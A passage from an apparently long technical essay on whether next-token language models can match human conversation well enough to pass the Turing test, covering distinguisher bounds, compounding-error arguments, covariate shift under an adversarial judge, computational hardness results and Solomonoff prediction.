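So if a distinguisher succeeds against a network, some slightly larger network has a lower loss. Therefore, if the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher of the permitted size has an advantage above ε. To check this, trainers only need to minimize the loss at each of the two sizes and compare the results, without finding a distinguisher or carrying out any of these steps.

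The loss can't keep dropping by that amount, since it starts no higher than the loss of a uniform guess and can't fall below zero. Cao and Vempala therefore pick the starting size at random from a long range, which gives a 90 per cent chance that the first two sizes are enough. For stretches of 500 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, though, trainers would have to detect an improvement of only 0.000005 nats per token.

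The network's size is manageable in theory. It doesn't depend on the length of the document, and it grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest distinguisher. Halving ε makes the network 16 times larger.

The running time is a much bigger problem. To compute the corrected probabilities, the larger network goes through every continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ continuations of only ten tokens. Repeated boosting multiplies the work, and the bound on running time grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as large numbers followed by their prime factors. The theorem therefore compares networks that may run far longer than any real computer could, and its guarantee doesn't cover the best network that runs in a reasonable time. It also assumes that training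 finds the lowest possible loss on the true distribution, and doesn't establish how much text that would take.

The definition of advantage also limits what the result shows about conversation. It averages over starting points in real text, so the network is always tested on continuing something a person wrote. The guarantee stays as strong for longer documents because each stretch of k tokens starts from human text. Cao and Vempala present their result as an answer to the worry that errors accumulate, but a machine 5,000 tokens into a conversation is continuing its own earlier replies, and the theorem doesn't cover its next 50 tokens.

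### Do small errors multiply?

The best-known objection to next-token prediction concerns exactly this situation. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

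If e is 1 per cent, only 37 per cent of answers are correct at 100 tokens, and fewer than 1 per cent at 500. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun's formula is about correct answers, but people make mistakes too. A predictor with exactly the human probabilities would make the same mistakes as people and correct them just as often. To use the formula to argue that a predictor can't match people, we have to define e as the chance that it departs from what a person would have written.

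Even then, most departures may not matter. In the two-word case with an excess loss of 0.0001, the machine replaces one word with the other in about 0.7 per cent of positions, so it has about a 3 per cent chance of getting through 500 tokens without a replacement. The best judge is still right only 56 per cent of the time, because a person might have used either word. The formula instead fits errors that no person would ever make. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of being such an error, the judge would almost always catch the machine within 500 tokens.

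LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent, which he himself called "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Brando Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two more assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every position and that the model can never recover from an error. He expects the decline to be gentler if any of the three is false.

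That isn't always so, because one error can make the next more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks where every step has a single right answer. The errors were not independent, and accuracy dropped sharply at a certain length, where the exponential formula predicted a smooth decline. In the fitted model, the error rate grows by a factor of between 1.003 and 1.10 with each added step. Conversation leaves more room for error than these tasks, since many replies are acceptable at any point, but a machine that has started to talk nonsense might well continue.

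The more important assumption is that a model cannot recover from an error. In the forum debate *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the writer Gwern pointed out that models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula rules out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it stays within a set distance of a reference text. By that standard, a single wrong token makes an output unacceptable only if the permitted distance is zero.

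Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose the machine has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each token and, once off, a 20 per cent chance of getting back at each token. The share of its tokens that are off track then levels off at about 5 per cent. A judge who reads the whole transcript can still count the lapses, about five in 500 tokens, but they help her tell the machine from a person only if people lapse at a different rate or in a different way.

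Another participant in the forum debate argued that a model can learn to recover from a kind of mistake only if its training text shows people recovering from it. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to carry on after one. It has far fewer examples of people correcting a mistaken line of thought, because they mostly do that in private and publish the result. If this is right, a model should stay coherent for much longer in casual chat than in a scientific paper. The participant had also tried GPT-4 at chess, and it played legal and decent moves until about move 30, then lost track of the board.

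In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that the error rate is constant. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that these tokens carry nearly all the risk of serious error. A 500-token text would contain about 45 of them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of error and the rest are safe, about 64 per cent of such texts would be free of serious errors, compared with less than 1 per cent by LeCun's calculation.

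This slows the decline, but if key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text, the probability still falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler decline by assuming that key tokens become rarer as a text grows, perhaps because a long argument relies on a limited number of decisions. They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

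### When length does no harm

LeCun assumes that e stays fixed as the text gets longer. But training on longer conversations also gives a model more evidence about each of its errors, which can completely cancel the effect of length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded examples. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the experts are the people who wrote the text.

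Earlier theory gave pessimistic results. It measured how often a learner disagreed with the expert at a single step, and one mistake could lead to mistakes at every remaining step, so the total error could grow with the square of the conversation's length. Foster and colleagues analyzed log loss instead. Summed over a conversation, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the whole conversation, so minimizing it selects the model that gives the observed conversations the highest probability.

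Suppose the trainers choose from a finite set of M candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and have N sample conversations. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

This formula does not depend on the length of the conversations. With a million candidates, 100,000 conversations and δ at 1 per cent, TV is at most 0.02, so the best judge is right at most 51 per cent of the time, whether the conversations are 50 tokens long or 5,000. Real networks have billions of adjustable numbers, so M is far larger, and it would take tens of billions of conversations for the formula to give any limit.

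Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction experimentally. They trained programs to imitate an expert at controlling a simulated walking robot and at playing an Atari game, and the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in simplified text-generation experiments, though the researchers call those results "more nuanced".

The crucial condition is that one of the candidates is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when none is, which statisticians call *misspecification*. They measured the gap between distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, which is closely related to total variation and runs from 0 to 2. In some cases, a candidate with a small distance ε² is available, but training on log loss picks another whose distance grows as about ε² times the length of the text, levelling off near the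 maximum. More data doesn't help, because the worse candidate has the lowest log loss.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows how training can make such a bad choice. Suppose one conversation in 500 is of an unusual kind, each conversation is 500 tokens long, and the model has a single adjustable number for both kinds. Getting the unusual conversations wrong can add at most 0.004 to the squared distance, because they are so rare. But log loss counts the error at each of their 500 tokens, which can add about one nat to the average loss per conversation. Training therefore sets the number to suit the unusual conversations, and the model gets the ordinary ones wrong. A judge would prefer a model that gets the ordinary ones right, since she will almost certainly see one of those.

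Changing the single-token loss doesn't solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for any method that minimizes a sum of losses over single tokens, the distance is in some cases larger than necessary by a factor proportional to the length. The mismatch in their worst case is already extremely small, so the proof doesn't show that the effect is this large in practical models. A method that compares the probabilities of whole texts avoids the growth, but it takes too much computation to run on large models. They also showed that no fast algorithm can do much better than token-by-token training, even for a very simple family of predictors, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

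Real language models are probably misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a limited-capacity model that has to represent all the text on the internet. Some excess loss per token then remains however much text the model learns from, and *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) describes how such errors accumulate when measured by the KL divergence of the whole text. So LeCun is right that an imperfect predictor does worse as the text gets longer. But how much worse depends on the size of the excess loss and the kind of errors behind it. At 0.0001 nats per token, even an ideal judge would do little better than guessing after 500 tokens.

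## Does the argument survive a judge who chooses the questions?

Trainers measure a machine's loss on recorded text, in which the writers chose what to ask and discuss. In a Turing test, the judge chooses, and she can steer the conversation towards whatever the machine does worst. A guarantee based on recorded text may therefore not hold in the test.

### Only the replies count

Cryptographers face the same difficulty, because an attacker can choose what to feed into a cipher. In *Indistinguishability of Random Systems*, Maurer (2002) describes any query-answering system by the probability of each reply, given all the queries and replies so far. Both a person in a conversation and a machine fit this description.

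Let J(q | h) be the probability that the judge types q after history h. Let p(a | h, q) and m(a | h, q) be the probabilities that the person and the machine then reply a. A transcript with k questions has probability

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{k} J(q_i\mid h_i)\,p(a_i\mid h_i,q_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q=\prod_{i=1}^{k} J(q_i\mid h_i)\,m(a_i\mid h_i,q_i)$$

depending on who replied. The judge doesn't know which of them she is talking to, so J is the same in both products and cancels when we divide:

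$$\frac{P}{Q}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(a_i\mid h_i,q_i)}{m(a_i\mid h_i,q_i)}$$

All the judge's evidence comes from the replies, but her questions determine which histories arise, and so which of the machine's errors she sees. Her test depends on the machine's average error over the histories she creates, whereas training lowers its average error over the histories that people happened to write. A history that never occurs in human text adds nothing to the training loss, so a machine could have no excess loss on human text and still answer a brand-new question with gibberish.

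Maurer's description also covers questions that nobody has ever asked, for which Mahoney's division by P(q) fails. A person would still give some reply to such a question, so p(a | h, q) still makes sense.

### How much can the loss rise?

Statisticians call this problem *covariate shift*. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) define it in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*: the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, but the probability of each output given the input stays the same. Here the inputs are histories and the outputs are the next tokens.

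Let d(h) be the machine's excess loss on the next token after history h. Let r(h) be the frequency of that history in the training text and j(h) its frequency with this judge. If no history is more than C times likelier with the judge than in the training text, then

$$\sum_h j(h)\,d(h)\;\le\; C\sum_h r(h)\,d(h)$$

because d(h) is never negative. The excess loss she meets is at most C times the excess loss in training. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, prove a similar bound for robots that learn from human demonstrations.

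With C = 100, an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token can become 0.01, which is too large to guarantee anything about a 500-token conversation. Two questions are enough to reach a ratio of 100 if the judge is ten times more likely to ask each one than people in the training text were at the same point. Five such questions give a ratio of 100,000. The ratio also starts well above one if most of the training text is not conversation.

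Some machines would reach the worst case given by the bound. Suppose a machine has an excess loss of 5 nats per token when it answers one odd kind of question, and none otherwise. If such answers make up one token in 100,000 of the training text, its average excess loss is 0.00005 nats per token. But if a judge asks only that kind of question, the excess loss is 5 nats per token, and each token from a person shifts her odds by a factor of about 150 on average.

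More training data can make up for a finite ratio. Ma and colleagues studied the simpler problem of fitting a curve to noisy points. For the simplest family of curves, their upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the ratio, so a ratio of 100 requires roughly 100 times as many examples to keep the same bound.

Foster and colleagues proved that longer conversations need not make the imitation worse, but their theorem doesn't remove this problem. It assumes that the imitator will act in the same environment that produced the recordings, and in a conversation the environment is the other speaker.

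### Questions that people seldom write down

Most people could respond to any of these requests, but few have ever written anything like them:

- "Rest your whole hand on the keyboard, press send, and tell me which finger did most of the typing."
- "Which of my questions so far would have annoyed your grandmother?"
- "Leave out every second word of your next message, then send me the missing words."
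- "If I posted you a bowl of soup, what would come through the letterbox first?"

If a history never occurs in the training text, C is infinite and the bound gives no limit. For Spencer and colleagues, the hardest case combines an infinite ratio with a family of models that can't represent the expert exactly. Errors can then grow with the square of the length unless the learner can consult the expert while it acts.

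A low loss on recorded text doesn't guarantee that the machine will answer as a person would, though its training text may cover soup and letterboxes well enough for it to do so.

The judge can also base each question on the last reply. Suppose a machine names one of 100 films as its favourite, each equally often, and goes wrong only when someone asks about the film it has just named. A judge who prepared a question about one film in advance would expose the machine in one conversation in 100, while a judge who asked about whichever film it named would expose it every time.

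This advantage disappears if the match is perfect. Lanzenberger and Maurer proved in *Coupling of Random Systems* that if two systems give the same distribution of replies to every fixed list of questions, a judge who adapts her questions can't tell them apart either.

### When a machine takes its own words as evidence

In a live exchange, the machine's own replies become part of the text it continues. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that cannot determine who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In the training text, statements of authorship mostly came from people who knew who the author was, so once the guess is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

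Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the mechanism and demonstrate it with a gambling problem that works like five slot machines. One slot machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A program has exactly the right probabilities for predicting such experts, but nobody tells it which slot machine is best this time. It then has to play by sampling from its own predictions:

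1. The program happens to choose slot machine 3.
2. An expert would be six times likelier to choose number 3 if it were the best (0.6 against 0.1). The program therefore multiplies its odds on number 3, compared with any other, by six.
3. Number 3 pays nothing. That is a third as likely if it is the best (0.25 against 0.75), so the program divides the odds by three.
4. The odds on number 3 have doubled, even though it lost.

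The program is now more likely to choose number 3 again. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, it chose number 3 in 19 rounds and won only five. Number 1 was the best, but the program settled on it in just one of three runs.

The mistake is in step 2. An expert's choice is evidence because the expert knows which slot machine is best, but the program chose at random. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the program's own choices as *interventions*, a term from the theory of cause and effect for events that someone imposes on a system from outside. If θ is the best slot machine, a the choice and o the outcome, the two ways of updating are

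$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad\quad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out the evidence from the choice itself. A loss now cuts the odds on number 3 to a third. With this rule, the program mostly played the best slot machine in the last ten rounds of all three runs.

To train a network to follow this rule, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The network makes its own choice, an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what he would have chosen at that point, and the network's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the network departs from what the recorded person did, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, since one that starts with the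 network's choice may come from someone who knew different facts. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) found the same contrast in experiments. In one setting, a program that learned from recordings picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely, while one that learned through live interaction matched the expert.

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining on the model's own actions also removes the problem, if the data include the results of those actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on a model's own writing without those results will only confirm its errors.

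This problem doesn't always matter for imitating a person. In the earlier example, after the machine said it has dinner at about nine, it was 82 per cent likely to name Madrid as its home. If it treated that reply as an intervention, it would say "Madrid" only 40 per cent of the time, and its transcripts would no longer match people's. No fact outside the transcript determines where the machine lives, so it should use its own words as evidence about the person it is playing.

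The slot machines are different because one of them is the best no matter what the program does. A conversation is like this when the judge knows a relevant fact that the machine being judged doesn't. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says there are tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but when he asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers.

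### What the text leaves out

People's replies depend on the date, the room they are in, how their body feels and what they privately remember. Text records these things only in part. Let z stand for everything of this kind that affects a reply. Text alone can at best teach a predictor the average over all the situations that fit the transcript:

$$p(a\mid h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,z)$$

The C bound doesn't help here, because it allows the questions to change but not the probabilities of the answers. Suppose 30 per cent of people in recorded text answer yes to an ordinary question, "Is it dark outside yet?", and the machine says yes equally often. If the judge asks it on a winter evening, with the human contestant in the next room, any person there would say yes. The machine would say no 70 per cent of the time, and the judge could tell that this was wrong by looking out of the window.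 Spencer and colleagues note that hidden causes can spoil imitation even with unlimited data.

If the judge can't check z, the machine can invent it. For example, it can say it had toast for breakfast, at the same rate that people say so, and stick to that answer for the rest of the conversation.

| Judge's question | Who could know the answer | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| "What did you have for breakfast?" | Only the contestant | A plausible answer that it sticks to |
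| "How old were you when your brother was born?" | The contestant, though earlier answers may limit it | An answer that fits what it has already said |
| "What's the date?" | Everyone | A calendar |
| "What colour is the door behind you?" | The contestant and anyone who has seen the room | A camera or a description of the room |
| "What did I give you for your tenth birthday?" | The contestant and the judge, who is his sister | His memories |

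Developers can supply some of these facts by putting the date, the place and the day's news at the start of the transcript. Ortega and colleagues point out that treating one's own words as evidence does little harm when the available information largely reveals the hidden facts. But nobody can list everything a person might notice. For example, the judge could knock on the wall and ask the contestant how many knocks he heard. The organisers could prevent this by putting the contestants in distant places unknown to the judge, but she would then have fewer facts to check.

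### The premise that survives

The indistinguishability argument still works if, after every conversation history a judge could create, the machine produces each reply with the same probability as a human would. If the judge can check facts about the contestant's situation, the probabilities must be those of a person in that situation. P/Q is then 1 for every transcript, whatever the judge asks.

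An approximate version of the argument also survives. If the machine's excess loss is at most 0.0001 nats per token after every possible history, not just on average, the earlier limit of 58 per cent on the judge's accuracy over 500 tokens still holds, whatever she asks.

Lanzenberger and Maurer measure the distance between two systems by the total variation distance between their transcripts under the questioning that best tells them apart. They proved that if this distance is ε, we can fix in advance how the person and the machine would each answer every possible series of questions, and pair the two sets of answers so that they are identical with probability 1 − ε. This pairing doesn't change how either party behaves towards any judge.

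This premise is much stronger than assuming a low average loss. A machine can have a very low loss on recorded text and still make large errors on histories that the text rarely or never contains, and a judge who chooses her own questions can look for those histories.

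## Could any real machine compute and learn these probabilities?

Mahoney's argument requires a machine that can compute the probability of every human reply. There might be no procedure for computing these probabilities, or there might be one that takes longer than the age of the universe to run. Even if a fast procedure exists, it might be impossible to find by training on the text people have written. The first possibility is the easiest to settle.

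### Can the probabilities be computed at all?

These probabilities are computable in the mathematical sense if conversations have a maximum length. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits on what two people would ever exchange before one decided that the other was conscious. Only finitely many conversations fit within this limit, so a finite table could list what a person would do next after each one. A table of probabilities, rounded to enough decimal places, would work just as well for the indistinguishability argument. Such a table would be far too big to build, but any function with a finite table is computable.

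This also answers a well-known argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a computer reasoning by fixed formal rules can't establish that those rules are consistent. Lucas and Penrose held that human mathematicians can see that the rules are consistent, so no machine can simulate them. But even if people have this ability, they could only show it in a finite conversation, and the table would contain their words. Any real obstacle must therefore be the time, memory or program length that a machine would need.

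### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

Some text takes far more computation to predict than to write. Cao and Vempala give the example of sentences such as "The prime factors of 2021027 are 1009 × 2003." The writer picks two primes at random and multiplies them. A predictor gets the product first and has to factor it. A computer can instantly do the 169 divisions needed to find 1009 by trying the primes in order.

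The writer's job is still quick with two 300-digit primes, but trying primes in order to factor their product would take about 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Faster methods exist, but most experts believe that factoring a number this large is infeasible on ordinary computers. Since the product determines the factors, a perfect predictor would have no loss on them. A predictor that can only guess the first factor has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on it, and then finds the second by division.

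Cao and Vempala assume that any program whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits will factor at most 1 per cent of such products once the numbers are long enough. So for long enough numbers, the total variation distance between any ordinary next-token model's text and the real text is at least 0.99. The best judge is therefore right at least 99.5 per cent of the time, and she can catch most of the errors by multiplying the two factors.

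The task is hard only because the product comes before its factors. If the sentences instead read "1009 × 2003 = 2021027", a next-token model could pick the primes and then multiply them.

### A more general limit

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for logic puzzles. Each text is a formula followed by a solution. For example, the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" could be followed by 1101, which makes A, B and D true and C false. This solution is quick to check, but to give the right probability for its first digit, a predictor must determine whether the formula has any solution in which A is true.

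Computing these probabilities can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Any formula F can be extended with a new first variable X, so that the longer formula is solved either when every variable is false or when X is true and the other variables solve F. The longer formula always has a solution, but the first digit of a solution, which is 1 when X is true, can be 1 only if F has a solution too. A model that always gave the right probability for that digit could therefore be used to decide whether F has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for every formula. Lin and colleagues proved that even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is infeasible in general.

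In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about models that must obey a rule. The right probability for the next word depends on everything that might follow it, and for some rules no fast program can compute it. Suppose the rule bans the word "bad", and a model starts half its film reviews with "very" and half with "quite". After "very" it writes "bad" nine times in ten, and after "quite" it never does. If we discard every review that contains "bad", only about 9 per cent of the rest start with "very". If we instead block "bad" whenever it is about to appear, half the reviews still start with "very". A program can get exactly the right distribution by writing whole texts and discarding those that break the rule, but this is slow when most of them do.

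| Text | Assumption | What no fast next-token model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Products followed by their prime factors | Factoring is hard for nearly all products of two large random primes | Get closer than 0.99 in total variation distance |
| Formulas followed by solutions | No store of precomputed numbers of manageable size makes such puzzles quick to solve (NP ⊄ P/poly) | Get every next-token probability right to within a constant factor |
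| A model's texts that pass a quick check | Some puzzles with easily checked solutions are hard to solve (P ≠ NP) | Match the distribution exactly |

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though most computer scientists believe them. The one about precomputed numbers is stronger than P ≠ NP, and it lets Lin and colleagues show that their result holds however much data and computing power went into training the model.

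All these results concern texts that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a good enough model for conversations of a fixed length. The results about formulas and rules also don't show how often the hard cases occur. If they are rare, a judge may never encounter one. In the factoring example, however, almost every case is hard.

### Recorded text hides the work behind it

Text often contains the result of the writer's work without the work itself, so a predictor has to redo that work as it reads or have a higher loss. For example, a teacher setting an exercise often chooses the answer first, a crime novelist may know the murderer before writing chapter one, and a mathematician may publish a two-page proof after months of failed attempts.

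In a live conversation, the human contestant has the same kind of limits as the machine. If the judge asks for the factors of a 600-digit number, the contestant will probably say he has no idea, and the machine only has to say so as often as people do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* points out that factoring seems to be hard for both humans and computers, and that computers are better at it. So these hardness results show that a machine can't perfectly predict everything people have published, which is a harder task than talking like them.

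The problem can still arise in conversation, because a contestant can do hidden work before he speaks. Suppose the judge says, "Pick two huge primes, send me their product, and tell me the primes when I ask." A person with a computer could do this easily. A program that generates only the visible transcript would fail, because after sending a suitable product it couldn't recover the primes. It could succeed by first writing the primes in a private note, like the note that fixes the object in 20 questions. Lin and colleagues proved that private notes make next-token models more powerful when written before the visible text, but not when written after it.

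These notes make training harder because many different notes could lead to the same visible text. A program has to add up the contributions of all of them to find the probability of that text, which it needs to calculate the log loss.

### Does the brain show that it can be done?

Mahoney argues that modelling text is probably possible because the human brain does it. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. If a computer can simulate a brain with reasonable resources, some program of reasonable size can answer questions just as a particular person would.

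*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* considers the opposite view, that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. There is no compelling evidence for this view. Even if it is true, it would be very hard to prove, since mathematicians haven't even proved P ≠ NP, a plausible and precisely stated conjecture.

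The brain is good evidence that an exponential amount of computation isn't needed, but it doesn't establish the step in Mahoney's argument where the machine computes P(s) for every string. Like a loaded die, a brain can produce samples from a distribution without computing any probabilities.

Samples are enough for the Turing test, since a machine could simulate one randomly chosen person and give that person's answers throughout. Predicting the next token from only the visible text is harder, because at each point the predictor must weigh up all the people who might have produced the transcript so far.

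The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take exponential resources to find. Evolution and upbringing did produce brains that can hold a conversation, so some process can find such a system. But children also see, touch and move around, so this doesn't show that training on text alone would produce one.

### Working before answering

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) compare the model to a circuit of bounded depth, which can do many operations side by side but only a few one after another. If a question needs a long series of steps, the model can do better by writing down intermediate results in a *chain of thought*. This helps because each new token passes through all the layers again, and the model can build on what it wrote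 before.

According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit with T logic gates if it writes out T steps. In one experiment, models had to combine a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing.

Malach uses an even simpler predictor. A linear rule multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. No such rule can compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. Two linear rules can do it if the first writes down an intermediate token c:

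| a | b | c (1 if a + b ≥ 2) | Answer (1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a training set from which a linear next-token predictor can learn it. He also trained a fairly simple network, without the attention mechanism that transformers use, on multiplications with all the working shown. It got 96.9 per cent of four-digit multiplications exactly right, compared with 5.3 per cent for GPT-4 in an earlier test.

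However, the training text has to show the steps, and Malach warns that such text may be costly or even impossible to get. For conversation, the steps would include what people thought before they spoke, which hardly anyone writes down.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can in principle run any computer program. They gave it a prompt containing 2,027 rules. At each step, the model reads two symbols from a long string and adds the one or two symbols that the matching rule requires to the end. The reading window then moves along one place. They checked that the model followed every rule correctly and proved that the rules can simulate a universal computer.

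The simulation is extremely slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated machine one place to the right can take 980,400 steps. The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory, and a model that always picks its most likely token, whereas imitating people requires random choices. Most importantly, someone has to supply the program, and the proof doesn't show that the model contains a program for human conversation or that training could find one. Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that even an untrained network with random weights is almost certainly universal.

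Extra steps don't make every problem feasible either. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length. P contains the problems that ordinary computers can solve with the same limit on time, and it probably doesn't include factoring or the hardest logic puzzles.

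### An ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction in the 1960s, studied how well a predictor could learn with unlimited computing power. He defined a predictor that mixes every computable predictor. Each one is a program, and a program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs get more weight. The mixture works like the earlier mixture of speakers, except that it includes every source a computer could simulate.

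Suppose a program of L bits computes the true probabilities P. Since P is part of the mixture M, the mixture gives every text x at least 2^(−L) times its true probability:

$$M(x)\ge 2^{-L}P(x)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad -\log_2 M(x)\le -\log_2 P(x)+L$$

The mixture's total loss is therefore at most L bits more than the loss of a predictor that used the true probabilities from the start. This bound holds however long the text is, so the average excess loss per token shrinks towards zero as the text grows, a result known as *Solomonoff's convergence theorem*.

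Mahoney quotes a 1986 estimate that a person's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. If a program of that length could produce the human probabilities, the theorem would guarantee an average excess loss of at most 0.0001 nats per token after about 7 trillion tokens of human text. If the program needed one bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections, the same guarantee would require 100,000 times as much text. Mahoney estimates that a person processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, so it would take more than three billion people to process that much. These amounts are upper limits, and the ideal predictor might learn much faster.

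No computer can run this predictor, because it has to take account of every program, including those that run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all the programs that do this. Mahoney gives a short proof of a closely related fact, that no program can work out the length of the shortest program that prints any given text. If one could, a program shorter than 10,000 bits could use it to find and print the first text whose shortest program has at least 10,000 bits. This is a contradiction, because a program shorter than 10,000 bits would then print that text.

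Restricting the mixture to programs of limited length and running time makes it computable, but the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and a program for human conversation would be far longer than 1,000 bits.

Mahoney gives another example of how far a real learner can fall short of the ideal one: a billion zero bytes encrypted with the standard cipher AES and the password "foobar". A short program can produce this data, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict it almost perfectly. It would look like random noise to any real predictor that hadn't guessed the password or broken the cipher. Ordinary text is presumably much easier to predict, since people learn to do it fairly well, but the convergence theorem doesn't prove that it is.

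### Learning from the text there is

Trainers have a limited amount of text, and some questions hardly ever appear in it. If a question comes up in one conversation in a billion, and the trainers have 100 million conversations, there is a 90 per cent chance that they have no example of it. Even with 100 examples, if people are about equally likely to answer yes or no, the estimated share of yeses will typically be off by about five percentage points. An error of that size adds 0.005 nats to the loss on the answer, which is 50 times the excess loss of 0.0001 that would keep a judge close to guessing over 500 tokens.

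A model doesn't have to learn the answers to each question separately, because it can draw on similar questions. This works well if people answer similar questions in similar ways. But someone who would lend his brother a coat might refuse to lend him a toothbrush, and a model that had learned from many examples of lending coats could predict the wrong answer about the toothbrush.

Mahoney considers it an open question whether a machine can learn a full language model from raw text alone. He is optimistic, because it seems to him that people can learn from words anything that a judge can test in words. A blind person, for example, can know that the sky is blue because someone said so. But a machine that learns only from text can learn this fact only if someone has written it down, or has written enough for the machine to infer it.

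Private matters are especially hard to learn about from public text, because people choose what to publish. If a judge asks, "Have you ever read your partner's messages?", the contestant may admit to a stranger that he has, though he would never post it under his own name. A model trained on public posts would learn how often people admit it in public, and more posts of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. To learn how often people admit it to a stranger, the model would need records of private conversations between strangers. Chatbot companies have huge numbers of private conversations, but the people in them knew they were talking to a machine.

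## How close do existing systems come?

Until recently, machines did badly at Turing's three-party game, and judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported the first clear success in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a test with longer conversations.

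### Five-minute conversations

Each judge exchanged messages with two hidden parties on a split screen, one a person and the other a machine. The judge wrote first, no message could exceed 300 characters, and after at most five minutes the judge had to say which party was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as the judge and four as the human being judged. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

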